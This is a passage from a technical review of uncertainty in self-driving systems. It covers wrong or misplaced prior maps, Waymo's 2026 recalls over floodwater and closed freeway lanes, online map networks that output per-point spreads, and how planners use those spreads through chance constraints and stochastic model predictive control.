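Without the retraining, the network did not suppress the false lines, and it scored considerably worse with a wrong map than with no map (22.4%). A map of another real place lowered the score more than a map of a random point, probably because it looks like a plausible map for a car on a road.

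The retrained network scored 24.0% even when every map in the test was wrong, compared with 22.4% for the baseline network, which never had a map. This is odd because a map of the wrong place can hardly show where the lanes are, and Monninger and colleagues do not explain it. After retraining, replacing a correct map with a wrong one lowered the score by only 0.7 points, compared with 8.8 points before, because the network had learned to mostly ignore the map. Most of its lead over the baseline must therefore come from something other than correct map data.

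The 1.6-point lead may come from the training itself, since unreliable map input may stop a network from memorising its examples, just as adding noise to training images does. A network trained on carelessly aligned maps scored 26.8% on well-aligned ones, slightly better than the 26.6% of a network trained on well-aligned maps, which weakly suggests the same effect. The network with a map input also has extra layers that the baseline lacks, and its larger size may explain the lead. Any map from the recordings may also be a little useful because it always shows a road under the car, but random points scored no worse after retraining, which counts against that idea. The paper gives only one score for each setting, so some of the lead could be luck in training.

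Running the retrained network with an empty map input would test whether the wrong maps help. If it still scored about 24%, they would be contributing nothing. Until someone runs this test, the result is evidence that a network can learn to work despite a wrong map, but not that a wrong map is useful.

The retraining that protects against wrong maps also lowered the score with a correct map from 26.6% to 24.7%. If the map is wrong in fewer than about 23% of places, the network without the retraining has the better average score. Real maps are presumably wrong far less often than that, so an engineer who optimises the average would choose the network that fails badly when the map is wrong. The average is a poor guide to safety here, because the few places where the map is wrong may also be the places where people are working on the road.

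Swapping the whole map is also an unusual kind of error. Monninger and colleagues point out that real maps are mostly correct and wrong only in places, for example at roadworks. They simulated this more closely by deleting map lines at random. Once more than 70% of the lines were missing, the network without special training did worse than with no map at all. It had apparently learned to treat a blank on the map as the absence of a road. This is similar to confusing free space with never-observed space, since a blank can mean either "no road" or "nobody has mapped this". Deleting 10% of the lines during training gave the best results over the whole range of missing lines.

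The paper's example of the network relying too much on the map is less convincing. On a dark street, the network omitted a side road on the left that was missing from the map, but the baseline network, which had no map, omitted the same road.

### Correct maps in the wrong place

A detailed map has to be placed more precisely than a coarse one. In *D2HDMap*, Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) gave a network the centre line of every lane, in areas 60 m long, and added random errors to the car's position. The network scored 44.8% with no position error and 37.8% without the centre lines.

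| Standard deviation of the position error | Trained without position errors | Trained with position errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 39.1% | 38.8% |
| 1.0 m | 32.2% | 36.0% |

The stored lane lines therefore helped when the position error was 0.5 m, but at 1.0 m they gave worse results than having no stored map, even after special training. The comparison slightly understates the map's value, because the same position errors also displaced the network's record of what it had drawn in earlier frames, which would happen without the stored map too. For the coarse road lines in NavMapFusion, training with a 1 m error preserved the full score until the error in the test exceeded 3 m. Part of that tolerance comes from looser scoring, but a line that marks only the rough course of a road is also less precise to begin with, so the same error makes less difference to it.

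Shon and colleagues also warn that a network trained with a full HD map learns to copy the answers from the map instead of using its cameras. Their network scored 80.7% with such a map and 38.4% when they removed it, a much larger drop than with lane centre lines alone. The drop is large mostly because the map supplied the answers and so raised the first score. If copying had weakened the network's use of its cameras, it should have scored lower without its map than the centre-line network did without its own, but it scored slightly higher (38.4% against 37.8%).

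### Noticing that the road has changed

To find changes, the vehicle predicts what its sensors should detect if the map is right and compares this with what they do detect. A mismatch can occur because the road has changed, a lorry is blocking the view, the detector has made a mistake, or the vehicle's estimate of its position is wrong.

Suppose there is a 1% probability that a crew has removed a particular lane marking. The camera detects the marking 90% of the time if it is there and falsely detects it 5% of the time if it is gone. A failure to detect it is therefore 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 times as probable if the marking is gone. The probability that it is gone rises to 9% after one failure, 48% after two and 90% after three. This assumes that the failures are independent, which they are not if the same puddle glare affects all three frames. As with the pedestrian behind the van, failing to detect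 the marking gives no evidence about whether it is there while a lorry hides it.

An unexpected object is usually stronger evidence of a map error than a missing object is. Suppose a lane has a 0.1% chance of being closed, and the detector reports cones in 80% of closed lanes but only 0.1% of open ones. One report raises the chance of a closure to 44%. The strength of this evidence depends almost entirely on how rarely the detector reports cones that aren't there, which engineers can measure on ordinary drives.

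Position errors and road changes usually produce different mismatches with the map. If every line, kerb and sign appears half a metre to the left of where the map puts it, the vehicle has probably misjudged its own position, but if one line has moved and everything else matches, the road has probably changed. The two can be harder to tell apart when a roadworks crew shifts all the lanes sideways together. A car that locates itself by lane markings alone could then match the new markings to the old map and compute a wrong position with high confidence. To detect the error, it needs to check its position against something the crew has not moved, such as a bridge or a building.

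The vehicle also has to decide what to do while the probability of a change is still only 44%. It could slow down to get more readings, plan from its cameras for that stretch, ask a remote operator for help or take another route. It can also report the change so that other cars get an updated map. A series of safety recalls in 2026 made public what a robotaxi company has its cars do in these situations.

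### Waymo's flooded road and closed freeway lanes

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 after one of them drove into floodwater. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, a car without passengers came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April. The car detected water that was potentially too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and carried on.

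The failure was in how the car responded to a correct but uncertain warning. Its sensors had detected the water, and its map had not hidden it. Slowing down is sensible if a closer look will resolve the uncertainty, but a closer look at the surface of floodwater may not reveal its depth. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted driving in certain weather and changed the cars' maps to keep them away from faster roads at risk of flooding. A map can carry warnings about a place as well as its geometry, although such a restriction also keeps cars off roads that turn out to be dry.

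The next recall concerned closed freeway lanes and covered 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo first filed in June, in six events in Phoenix in April the cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction.

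The filing leaves the field for the cause blank and does not attribute the defect to an outdated map. According to the filing's description, the cars could enter construction zones at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. These problems need different repairs. Better change detection would help a car that has not recognised a closure, but not one that has recognised it and still enters the closed lane to avoid another hazard.

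The filing describes the Phoenix roadworks as planned in advance, so someone knew about them before the cars set out, but it does not specify whether the cars' maps included them. Waymo's remedy included operational changes to better identify planned construction zones. This suggests that the company could have identified such zones better, but it does not establish that the maps were at fault.

The software part of the remedy improved the recognition of construction zones and ranked them higher among freeway hazards. The cars now also slow down when they detect that they *may* be in a construction zone. Waymo also expanded remote staff support for cars that have entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

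The problem came back in the autumn. Three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to a California Department of Motor Vehicles spokesperson in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Another car appeared to try to get around a highway patrol vehicle holding back traffic. The department barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the corrective action after May. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, which affected five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

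Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles and lists eight events between 1 October and 6 November, then three more on 9 November. None led to a collision or an injury. Eleven events without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as 24% per event, so they don't show that driving into a closure is safe.

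The other recall involved a temporary change to the traffic rules rather than the road. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. An officer's instructions override the map and the traffic lights, and they still apply while the officer is out of sight. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem by 6 November.

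The only explanation Claims Journal quotes for cars driving in closed lanes is that a car may enter one and keep driving in "unusual circumstances." Neither Waymo's statement nor the department's explanation mentions an outdated map. In late November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

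## Road maps built while driving

A car whose stored map is missing or out of date can still use an online map, which a network draws from the car's camera images during the drive. Most mapping networks output only their best estimate of each line on the map, so the planner cannot tell a boundary hidden behind a parked lorry from one in plain view beside the car.

### From camera images to lane lines

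Mapping networks often use six cameras that together cover every direction. The network extracts features from each image and rearranges them into a grid of the ground seen from above, called a bird's-eye view. A decoder then turns the grid into a list of lines. Each line is a series of points and has a confidence for each class, such as divider or crossing. The map typically covers an area 60 m long and 30 m wide, centered on the car.

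Changing the view is difficult because an image shows the direction from the camera to a lane marking but not the distance. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), a study of how researchers test these networks, describes two common solutions. Some networks estimate each pixel's depth and project its features onto the ground. Others start from each cell of the ground grid and collect features from the pixels where that cell should appear.

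Both become less precise with distance. If a camera is 1.5 m above flat ground, an error of 0.1 degrees in its tilt shifts the estimated position of a marking by about 0.12 m when the marking is 10 m away, and by about 1 m when it is 30 m away.

### A spread for every point

Gu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. They changed only the last layer of existing mapping networks and the loss that training minimises. For each coordinate of each point, the network now outputs an estimate μ and a scale b, which define a Laplace distribution over the true coordinate v:

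f(v) = (1 / 2b) · exp(−|v − μ| / b)

This curve has a sharp peak at μ and a standard deviation of √2 times b. The loss, summed over both coordinates of every point, is

ln(2b) + |v − μ| / b

This loss, like the one for the predicted variances of object detectors, is lowest when the predicted spread is close to the typical error, but it penalizes outliers less. An error of ten times b adds 10 to it, while an error of ten standard deviations adds 50 to the Gaussian loss. Gu and colleagues found training with Gaussians unstable, and a few badly misplaced points may be part of the reason.

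The spread rose where the cameras had the least information. In one scene, a roadside call box and a parked car hid part of the road, and the networks predicted the lines there with a wide spread. The spread was narrower for StreamMapNet, which also uses earlier frames, because the same lines had been visible moments before. Spread also generally grew with distance from the car. At night, it rose for pedestrian crossings but stayed about the same for lane dividers and road boundaries, which headlights and street lamps often light up.

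None of this establishes that the spreads are the right size. Gu and colleagues left calibration to future work because measuring it requires matching points on a drawn line to points on the real one.

A Laplace distribution also has only one peak, so it cannot represent that a hidden road might either fork or continue straight. *MapDiffusion* (2025) instead generates several complete maps from the same images and uses the variance between them as its measure of uncertainty. In principle, some of these maps could contain the fork while others do not.

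### Passing the spread to a predictor

Other drivers mostly follow lanes, so a map helps to predict where they will go. Gu and colleagues tested whether including the spread in the map improves those predictions. They paired four mapping networks with two predictors, HiVT and DenseTNT, and trained each of the eight pairings with and without the spread. The data came from nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 drives of about 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore.

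The predictor uses two seconds of past motion to output six possible paths for the next three seconds. The prediction counts as a miss if all six paths end more than 2 m from the vehicle's actual position.

| Mapping network | HiVT misses, without → with spread | DenseTNT misses, without → with spread |
|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 9.8% → 8.3% | 35.4% → 35.0% |
| MapTRv2 | 9.9% → 8.6% | 41.4% → 39.1% |
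| MapTRv2 with lane centre lines | 8.5% → 7.3% | 15.2% → 15.9% |
| StreamMapNet | 9.3% → 8.6% | 25.7% → 23.6% |

With HiVT, the miss rate fell by between 7% and 15% in relative terms, and both distance errors fell in every pairing. DenseTNT's results were mixed. Its miss rate rose by 5% with lane centre lines, and its average error rose by 4% with MapTRv2, although its miss rate fell in that pairing.

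StreamMapNet's mean average precision fell from 77.9% to 70.4% when it also had to output uncertainty, according to the paper's appendix, while the other three networks changed by less than 1.5 points. StreamMapNet's drop contradicts the introduction's claim that mapping does not get worse, but not the abstract's claim that predictions improve. Both StreamMapNet scores may be inflated, because the researchers trained it on a re-divided version of nuScenes but tested it on the original test drives, some of which may have been in its training data. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (Shan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports only 63.3% for the same network.

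A better map did not always lead to better predictions. MapTRv2 produces much more accurate maps than MapTR, but the predictions based on them were no better. DenseTNT had a lower miss rate with centre lines drawn by a network (15.2%) than with the true ones (19.0%). Gu and colleagues explain that the network sometimes draws several centre lines in one lane, which gives DenseTNT more endpoints to choose from. A lower miss rate is therefore weak evidence that a map, or its spread, is correct.

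### Steady driving and changes of direction

In *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined when the spread helps. They compared how far the vehicle turned in the past two seconds with how far it turned in the next two. In 52% of cases, the two were almost the same because the vehicle was driving straight or holding a steady curve. In these cases, using the spread slightly increased the average error, from 0.3466 m to 0.3490 m. When the vehicle's motion was about to change, using the spread reduced the error.

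This pattern makes sense because past motion is a good guide while a vehicle keeps doing the same thing, but it does not reveal which lane a driver will follow when about to turn into a side road. However, the harm in the steady cases is only 2.4 mm, which could easily be chance variation in training. If the paper's overall averages cover the same cases, the error in the other 48% fell from about 0.46 m to 0.44 m, which is better evidence for a real effect.

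Zhang and colleagues use this finding to combine two predictions, one made with the spread and one without. A small network reads both sets of paths and outputs two weights, adding up to one, that are used to average them. The prediction without the spread got an average weight of 0.82 in steady driving and 0.37 otherwise, such as before a turn. Choosing the weights from the front camera's image worked worse, usually giving larger errors than never using the spread.

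Zhang and colleagues also changed the shape of the spread. Gu and colleagues treat the errors in a point's two coordinates as independent, which fits badly when a line runs diagonally across the grid. Suppose a point on such a line is uncertain by 1 m along the line but only 0.1 m across it. The standard deviation is then 0.71 m in each coordinate. If the software treats the two errors as independent, it computes an uncertainty of 0.71 m across the line too. That is about seven times the true value, in the direction that matters for staying in lane. Zhang and colleagues use a Gaussian with a correlation between the two coordinates (0.98 in this example), which preserves the narrow shape. With HiVT, this change alone cut the average error by 0.3% to 3.5% compared with the independent version.

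Their largest reported gain is with DenseTNT and lane centre lines, where the miss rate is 23.6% lower than with the earlier method. But when they reran the earlier method, it raised the miss rate from 17.2% without uncertainty to 20.8%, so their own 15.9% is only about 7.5% lower than using no uncertainty. The earlier method also raised DenseTNT's miss rate in two of the other three pairings, but it helped HiVT in all four. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the spread from the disagreement between two branches of the mapping network and found a similar split. All four HiVT miss rates fell, but DenseTNT's rose from 41.4% to 42.3% with MapTRv2. Whether map uncertainty helps therefore depends partly on whether the predictor can use it.

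### Errors that shift a whole line

Both the Laplace and the correlated Gaussian versions treat each point's error as independent of its neighbours' errors. Real errors often shift a whole line at once, for example when a camera is slightly misaligned. Suppose a line has 50 points, each with a sideways standard deviation of 0.5 m. If their errors were independent, they would largely cancel, and the line's average position would have a standard deviation of only 0.5/√50, or 0.07 m. A 0.5 m shift of the whole line would then be a seven-standard-deviation event, whereas it would be a one-standard-deviation event if a single misaligned camera caused all the errors.

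Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Matters*, let the network output covariances between all the points on a line. For 50 points with two coordinates each, the full matrix has 10,000 entries, and training a network to output them all directly proved unstable. They instead compute it as

Σ = D + L·Lᵀ

where D holds the independent noise of each coordinate and L holds 24 columns that describe ways in which the points move together, such as a sideways shift or a change in curvature. This needs only 2,500 numbers. Lines drawn at random from the resulting distribution are smooth, while those from the independent version are jagged.

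With lane centre lines, HiVT's miss rate fell from 8.5% without uncertainty to 5.6%, close to the 5.4% it achieved with the true map. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 8.5% matches the figure Gu and colleagues published after a shorter training run, and the new system also makes better use of the network's confidence that each line exists. In a fairer comparison using MapTR, with longer training and the same use of confidence, the miss rate was 8.0% with independent errors and 6.5% with correlated errors. The correlations therefore seem to help, though by less than the first comparison suggests. Gogoi and colleagues did not test whether modelling the correlations leads to safer plans.

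### From an uncertain map to a choice of path

A planner can use map uncertainty directly. An early example is *MP3* (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021), which represents the road as a grid of probabilities instead of as lines. Its planner adds a penalty equal to the car's speed multiplied by the standard deviation of the lane estimate, so slowing down reduces the penalty most where the lanes are unclear.

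*UncAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds the Laplace spread to two existing driving networks, each of which draws a map, predicts what other road users will do and plans a path. It outputs 100 map lines of 20 points each, and every point has two coordinates and two scales that measure their spread. It passes the scales on to prediction and planning. It also produces several candidate paths and rejects those that come too close to an uncertain road boundary or another road user.

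With VAD, one of the two driving networks, the average collision rate fell from 0.23% to 0.17%. The rate at which a corner of the car left the drivable area fell from 1.39% to 0.80%. With the other, SparseDrive, the rates fell from 0.10% to 0.07% and from 1.06% to 0.88%. For VAD, the researchers also added the parts one at a time:

| System | Collisions | Leaving the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
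| VAD alone | 0.23% | 1.39% |
| With estimated map uncertainty | 0.25% | 1.01% |
| With several candidate paths guided by the uncertainty | 0.19% | 1.06% |
| Also rejecting paths likely to hit something | 0.18% | 1.06% |
| Also rejecting paths near uncertain boundaries | 0.17% | 0.80% |

The evidence that using map uncertainty helps keep the car on the road is fairly good, since the car's record of staying on the road improved both when the network began estimating the uncertainty and when the planner began using it to reject paths. The evidence on collisions is weaker. Estimating the uncertainty did not reduce them alone, and most of the improvement came in the step that also introduced several candidate paths. The test set has about 6,000 moments, so a drop of 0.06 percentage points is about four moments. For the first second of the plan, the collision rate rose from 0.07% to 0.10%.

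The rule for rejecting paths can also rate a very uncertain boundary as less dangerous than a moderately uncertain one. It applies the formula from the training loss to the distance between the path and a boundary point, and treats a low value as dangerous. For a path 1 m from the estimated boundary in one coordinate, the value is 8.4 if the boundary's uncertainty b is 0.1 m, 1.7 if b is 1 m and 3.1 if b is 10 m. The value rises again at 10 m because the boundary's probability is spread over a wider range. A better basis for rejecting a path would be the probability that the boundary is really on the wrong side of it, which keeps rising across the three cases, from 0.002% to 18% and then 45%.

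### Familiar streets and recorded drives

Almost all these results come from recorded drives, in which the software never steers. Such recordings are a reasonable way to test whether the spread contains useful information, which it clearly does for HiVT, but a poor way to test safety. The miss rate counts only the best of six predicted paths, chosen after the outcome is known, while a planner has to act before then. In a recording, other drivers also cannot react to the planned path, and the car never has to recover from its own mistakes.

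Casas and colleagues' results show that distance from the recorded path can be a misleading measure of how well a system drives. After three seconds, a network trained to imitate human drivers was 1.36 m from the path, compared with 1.71 m for their system. But when each system controlled the car in simulation, the imitation network completed none of 164 difficult scenarios, while theirs completed 74%.

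*Localization Is All You Evaluate* found that 79% of the validation samples in the original nuScenes split are within 5 m of a training sample. A network can therefore score well by recognising a building and reproducing the road layout it learned beside it, which amounts to using a prior map stored in its weights. In the paper's tests, some networks lost more than 45 points of mean average precision when the training and test locations did not overlap.

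Gu and colleagues tested on the original division, and later prediction studies largely reused their set-up, so the results apply mainly to streets that appear in the training data. The spreads are probably too small on other streets, because training fits b to the network's errors on the training streets. Researchers have begun to correct this. *MapLightning* (2026), a mapping network, uses geographically separate training and test data by default.

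### Lines that flicker

A network redraws its map with every set of images, and a line can jump sideways or vanish from one map to the next even if each map is fairly accurate. If a lane divider disappears while the car is overtaking, for example, the planner may suddenly choose a different path.

Shan and colleagues measured this in 42 mapping networks and variants. They matched each drawn line to the same real line in two frames, corrected for the car's movement and computed

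stability = presence × (0.7 × location + 0.3 × shape)

Presence is 1 if the network detects the line in both frames or in neither, and 0.5 if it detects it in only one. The location value falls as the line shifts sideways between frames, and the shape value falls as its curvature changes. Scores ranged from 66.6 to 91.9 out of 100. A network that consistently misses a line still has a presence value of 1, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

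Accuracy and stability have a correlation of about 0.6 across the 12 networks in their main comparison, so their conclusion that the two are largely independent is too strong. But their tests of single networks show that one can improve while the other gets worse. Longer training raised MapTR's accuracy from 44.1% to 50.5% and lowered its stability from 71.6 to 68.2. Adding memory of past frames made both StreamMapNet and one version of MapTR more accurate, but it raised StreamMapNet's stability from 83.8 to 91.9 and lowered that version of MapTR's from 71.6 to 66.6.

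Engineers could also use flicker to check the stated uncertainty without a true map. Suppose a network gives a line a sideways standard deviation of 0.1 m in each frame. If the errors in two frames are independent, the line should typically move by about 0.14 m between them, and by less if the frames share some of their errors. Repeated jumps of 0.5 m would mean that the stated standard deviation is too small.

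A steady line proves much less, because a misaligned camera can put it in the same wrong place in every frame. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that people can also cause map errors deliberately. A spread that models random noise does not cover these deliberate errors.

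## Carrying uncertainty into prediction and planning

Besides lane lines, a planner needs the earlier stages to estimate where other road users are, what they are and where they may go next. Engineers can attach an uncertainty to each estimate, or they can pass on only best guesses and make the planner keep a fixed distance, say 1 m, from everything. The fixed distance is simple and needs almost no computation, so propagating uncertainty is worthwhile only if it works better.

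Giving the planner an uncertainty estimate improves on a fixed safety distance only under three conditions. Errors must vary from scene to scene; otherwise, engineers could measure them once and set the fixed distance to match. The best action must depend on the likely size of the error as well as on the best guess. The estimated spread must also be roughly right, or the planner will leave too little room in some places and too much in others.

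### Errors that vary with the scene

There is good evidence that detection errors vary in size. Chen and colleagues, whose driving system screens for unknown objects, grouped a detector's boxes in real street scenes by their stated uncertainty. The share of the predicted and true boxes' combined area that lay outside their overlap rose from 13% in the most certain group to 49% in the least certain. Stated uncertainty tracked this mismatch less closely for individual objects, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

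Wang, Wang and Yue (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation from sensor data to deep learning models in autonomous driving*, found that adding noise to the sensor data raised the uncertainty and made the models perform worse. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles by Quantifying Uncertainties*, found that a lidar detector's estimated uncertainty about a car grew with distance and as another vehicle blocked the view, especially along the hidden car's length. A planner that keeps the same distance from every car therefore leaves too much room around a nearby car in plain view, too little around a distant, half-hidden one, or both.

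### When the best guess is enough

In one well-known case, the best action does not depend on the spread at all. Say a car's offset from the centre of its lane has mean m and variance s². The car can shift sideways by u, and the cost is the square of the remaining offset plus r times the square of the shift. The expected cost is

E[(x + u)² + r·u²] = (m + u)² + s² + r·u²

The shift u does not affect the s² term, so the best shift is −m/(1 + r). With a mean offset of 0.4 m and r = 0.25, the car should move back 0.32 m whether the standard deviation is 0.1 m or 1 m.

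Over many time steps, the best controller still needs only the mean of the state estimate if the motion is linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian (the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case). The Kalman filter needs covariances to compute that mean, but the controller can ignore them without any loss. These assumptions describe keeping to an empty lane fairly well.

Obstacles break the result because the cost of a collision is not quadratic. It is zero until the vehicles touch and then jumps. Suppose the car has to pass a parked van, a detour of c metres costs c², and a collision costs 100. If s is the standard deviation of the clearance, the expected cost is

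c² + 100 · [1 − Φ(c/s)]

where Φ is again the cumulative bell curve. The best clearance is 0.36 m if s is 0.1 m and 0.88 m if s is 0.3 m. The best guess of the van's position is the same in both cases, so a planner that receives only the best guess cannot choose correctly between them.

### Chance constraints

It is hard to put a price on a collision, so many planners limit its probability instead. A chance constraint requires

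P(collision) ≤ δ

for a chosen limit δ. If the obstacle has a straight side and the position error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this becomes an ordinary safety margin of Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) · σ. For a 1% limit, the multiplier is 2.33, so a standard deviation of 0.3 m requires a margin of 0.70 m.

The margin is only as good as the error model behind it. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 m, the 0.70 m margin is only 1.17 standard deviations wide and the risk is about 12%. Other mistakes in the error model also raise the risk:

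| True distribution of the error | Risk with a 0.70 m margin |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.3 m | 1% |
| Laplace, same standard deviation | 1.8% |
| Gaussian, same standard deviation, but obstacle 0.3 m closer than estimated on average | 9% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.6 m | 12% |
| Any shape with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 m | Up to 16% |

A planner could protect itself against every possible shape, but at a 1% limit it would need a margin of almost 3 m.

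Li and colleagues built a chance-constrained planner on top of their lidar detector. The planner treats the self-driving car as a rectangle. A collision can occur only if another car's centre is on the inner side of all four edges, so the collision probability is at most the smallest of the four single-edge probabilities. The planner adds these upper bounds over all detected cars. It grows a tree of possible movements and abandons any branch where the total exceeds 5%.

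They compared it in simulation with a planner that assigns the same uncertainty to every car and one that uses no uncertainty estimate. The table shows each planner's results for lane changes in dense traffic, averaged over four moments in the manoeuvre.

| Uncertainty about the other cars | Collision-free paths | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 35.7 m |
| The same for every car | 99.8% | 38.9 m |
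| Estimated for each car | 95.8% | 36.3 m |

Ignoring uncertainty was clearly the least safe choice. Assuming a constant uncertainty led to fewer collisions than estimating it for each car, but made paths about 7% longer. In a left-turn test, both planners that used uncertainty found collision-free paths in 97% to 98% of trials. A smaller constant might have matched the estimates on both safety and path length, but the paper tests only one constant.

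A chance constraint also counts a scrape and a high-speed crash as equally bad, unlike measures such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the worst outcomes.

### Risk per step and risk per trip

The 1% limit in the worked example applies to a single moment. If a planner checks 50 positions along a path and allows a 1% risk at each, the risk over the whole path could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. It is about 40% if the errors are independent, and 1% if the error is the same at every position, as when a van is 0.5 m closer than estimated throughout.

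The planner can guarantee a limit for the whole path without knowing how the errors are related. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the planner can divide the 1% among the 50 positions and allow 0.02% at each. This increases the margin from 0.70 m to 1.06 m. But the new margin depends on the far tail of the bell curve, and Laplace errors with the same standard deviation would require 1.66 m.

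Li and colleagues define their constraint for the whole path, but their planner checks each position separately against the 5% limit. At the start of the lane-change test, its paths had about 30 positions, each with an estimated risk of 0.8% on average. If the errors at different positions were independent, the total risk would be about 21%. The planner failed to find a collision-free path in 6% of trials. If the estimated risks were about right, this suggests that errors at neighbouring positions were closely related.

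Small risks add up over a trip. A robotaxi that passed 100 parked cars with a 1% collision risk each time would hit at least one on 63% of its trips, if the risks were independent. A 1% limit makes sense only for plans that the vehicle will revise several times, with better measurements, before it reaches the obstacle. Keeping the risk per trip to one in a million would limit the risk of each of the 100 passes to one in 100 million. If errors are Gaussian, that requires a margin of 5.6 standard deviations, and nobody can check an error distribution that far out with a realistic amount of data.

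### Planning for several futures

A wider margin is a poor way to handle uncertainty about which of several paths another road user will take. If a car ahead may turn right or go straight, a single Gaussian covering both options peaks between the two paths. Predictors therefore often output several possible futures, each with its own probability and a Gaussian spread at every time step.

Stochastic model predictive control is one way to plan with such predictions. Ordinary model predictive control computes the best sequence of actions for the next few seconds, carries out the first one and then computes a new sequence from the latest measurements. The stochastic version adds chance constraints. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, compute one plan for each predicted future j, with probability pⱼ:

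minimise Σⱼ pⱼ · cost(planⱼ)

subject to P(collision | future j) ≤ δ at every step of every plan, and with the same first action in all plans.

The plans share their first action because the vehicle's observations do not yet show which possible future will occur. Later actions can differ because the vehicle will have more observations by then.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 15 m/s, and a car waiting in a side road 40 m ahead has a 10% chance of pulling out and blocking the lane. The self-driving car needs about 19 m to stop at 6 m/s². If it keeps its speed for another second, it will be 25 m away and can still stop, so the first action, which is shared by the plans for both futures, can be to carry on. If the side road is only 30 m ahead, one more second would leave 15 m, which is too little to stop. The first action then has to include some braking, even though the other car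 will probably stay where it is. If the self-driving car planned only for the most likely future, it would not brake in either case, and if it planned only for the worst, it would brake in both.

The method is cautious in that a future with a 1% probability restricts the plan as much as one with a 90% probability. But it does not cover every combination of the cars' futures, since five cars with three possible futures each would have 243 combinations, too many to plan for. Shah and colleagues instead assume that all cars follow their first future together, or all their second, and so on. The limit therefore does not strictly hold when one car follows its first future and another its second. Frequent replanning reduces the harm, because the vehicle carries out only the shared first action before it plans again.

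### The nuPlan study

Shah and colleagues used this planner to test whether uncertainty about an object's class is worth passing on. They paired it with two related predictors. Trajectron++ predicts paths from each object's past motion. HAICU is built on the same network but also takes in the detector's class probabilities, such as 60% cyclist and 40% pedestrian. A third predictor assumed that everyone keeps a constant velocity, with a fixed standard deviation of 0.14 m at every future time. It therefore works much like a fixed safety distance, the baseline that propagation must outperform.

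They ran all three in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives, with other cars that react to the self-driving car. The simulation is closed-loop, which means that each action affects what happens next. These are the results when the system looked 8 seconds ahead:

| | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop score, from 0 to 1 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Progress relative to a human driver | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
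| Average error of the best of five predictions | 5.70 m | 4.71 m | 3.87 m |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.95 | 3.29 | 1,720 |
| Calibration error | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably real. Its lead over constant velocity is 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.06, so it could easily be due to chance. For predictions 3 seconds ahead, the scores were 0.72, 0.64 and 0.70, and none of the differences was clear.

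Propagating class uncertainty also probably doesn't explain HAICU's win, because the test used nuPlan, which doesn't provide class probabilities. Both predictors were trained on another data set that does. At most, the study supports the claim that training on uncertain classes gave HAICU predictions that suited this planner better.

The calibration errors do not support Shah and colleagues' attribution of the result to better calibration. At 3 seconds, HAICU's error is slightly higher than Trajectron++'s (0.19 against 0.17), and constant velocity has the lowest (0.08). At 8 seconds, HAICU and Trajectron++ have equal errors. HAICU has a better negative log-likelihood than Trajectron++, but constant velocity has by far the worst and still got a much higher driving score than Trajectron++. None of the prediction measures in the table ranks the three predictors in the same order as their driving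 scores.

One clear difference is the width of the predictions. From the entropies in the paper, the typical region that Trajectron++ predicts for another car at 8 seconds covers about 6.5 times the area of HAICU's. Wide regions leave the planner little room, which would explain the poor progress. Shah and colleagues tested the effect of width by multiplying every predicted covariance by the same factor before passing it to the planner:

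| Factor | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with HAICU | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Score with Trajectron++ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

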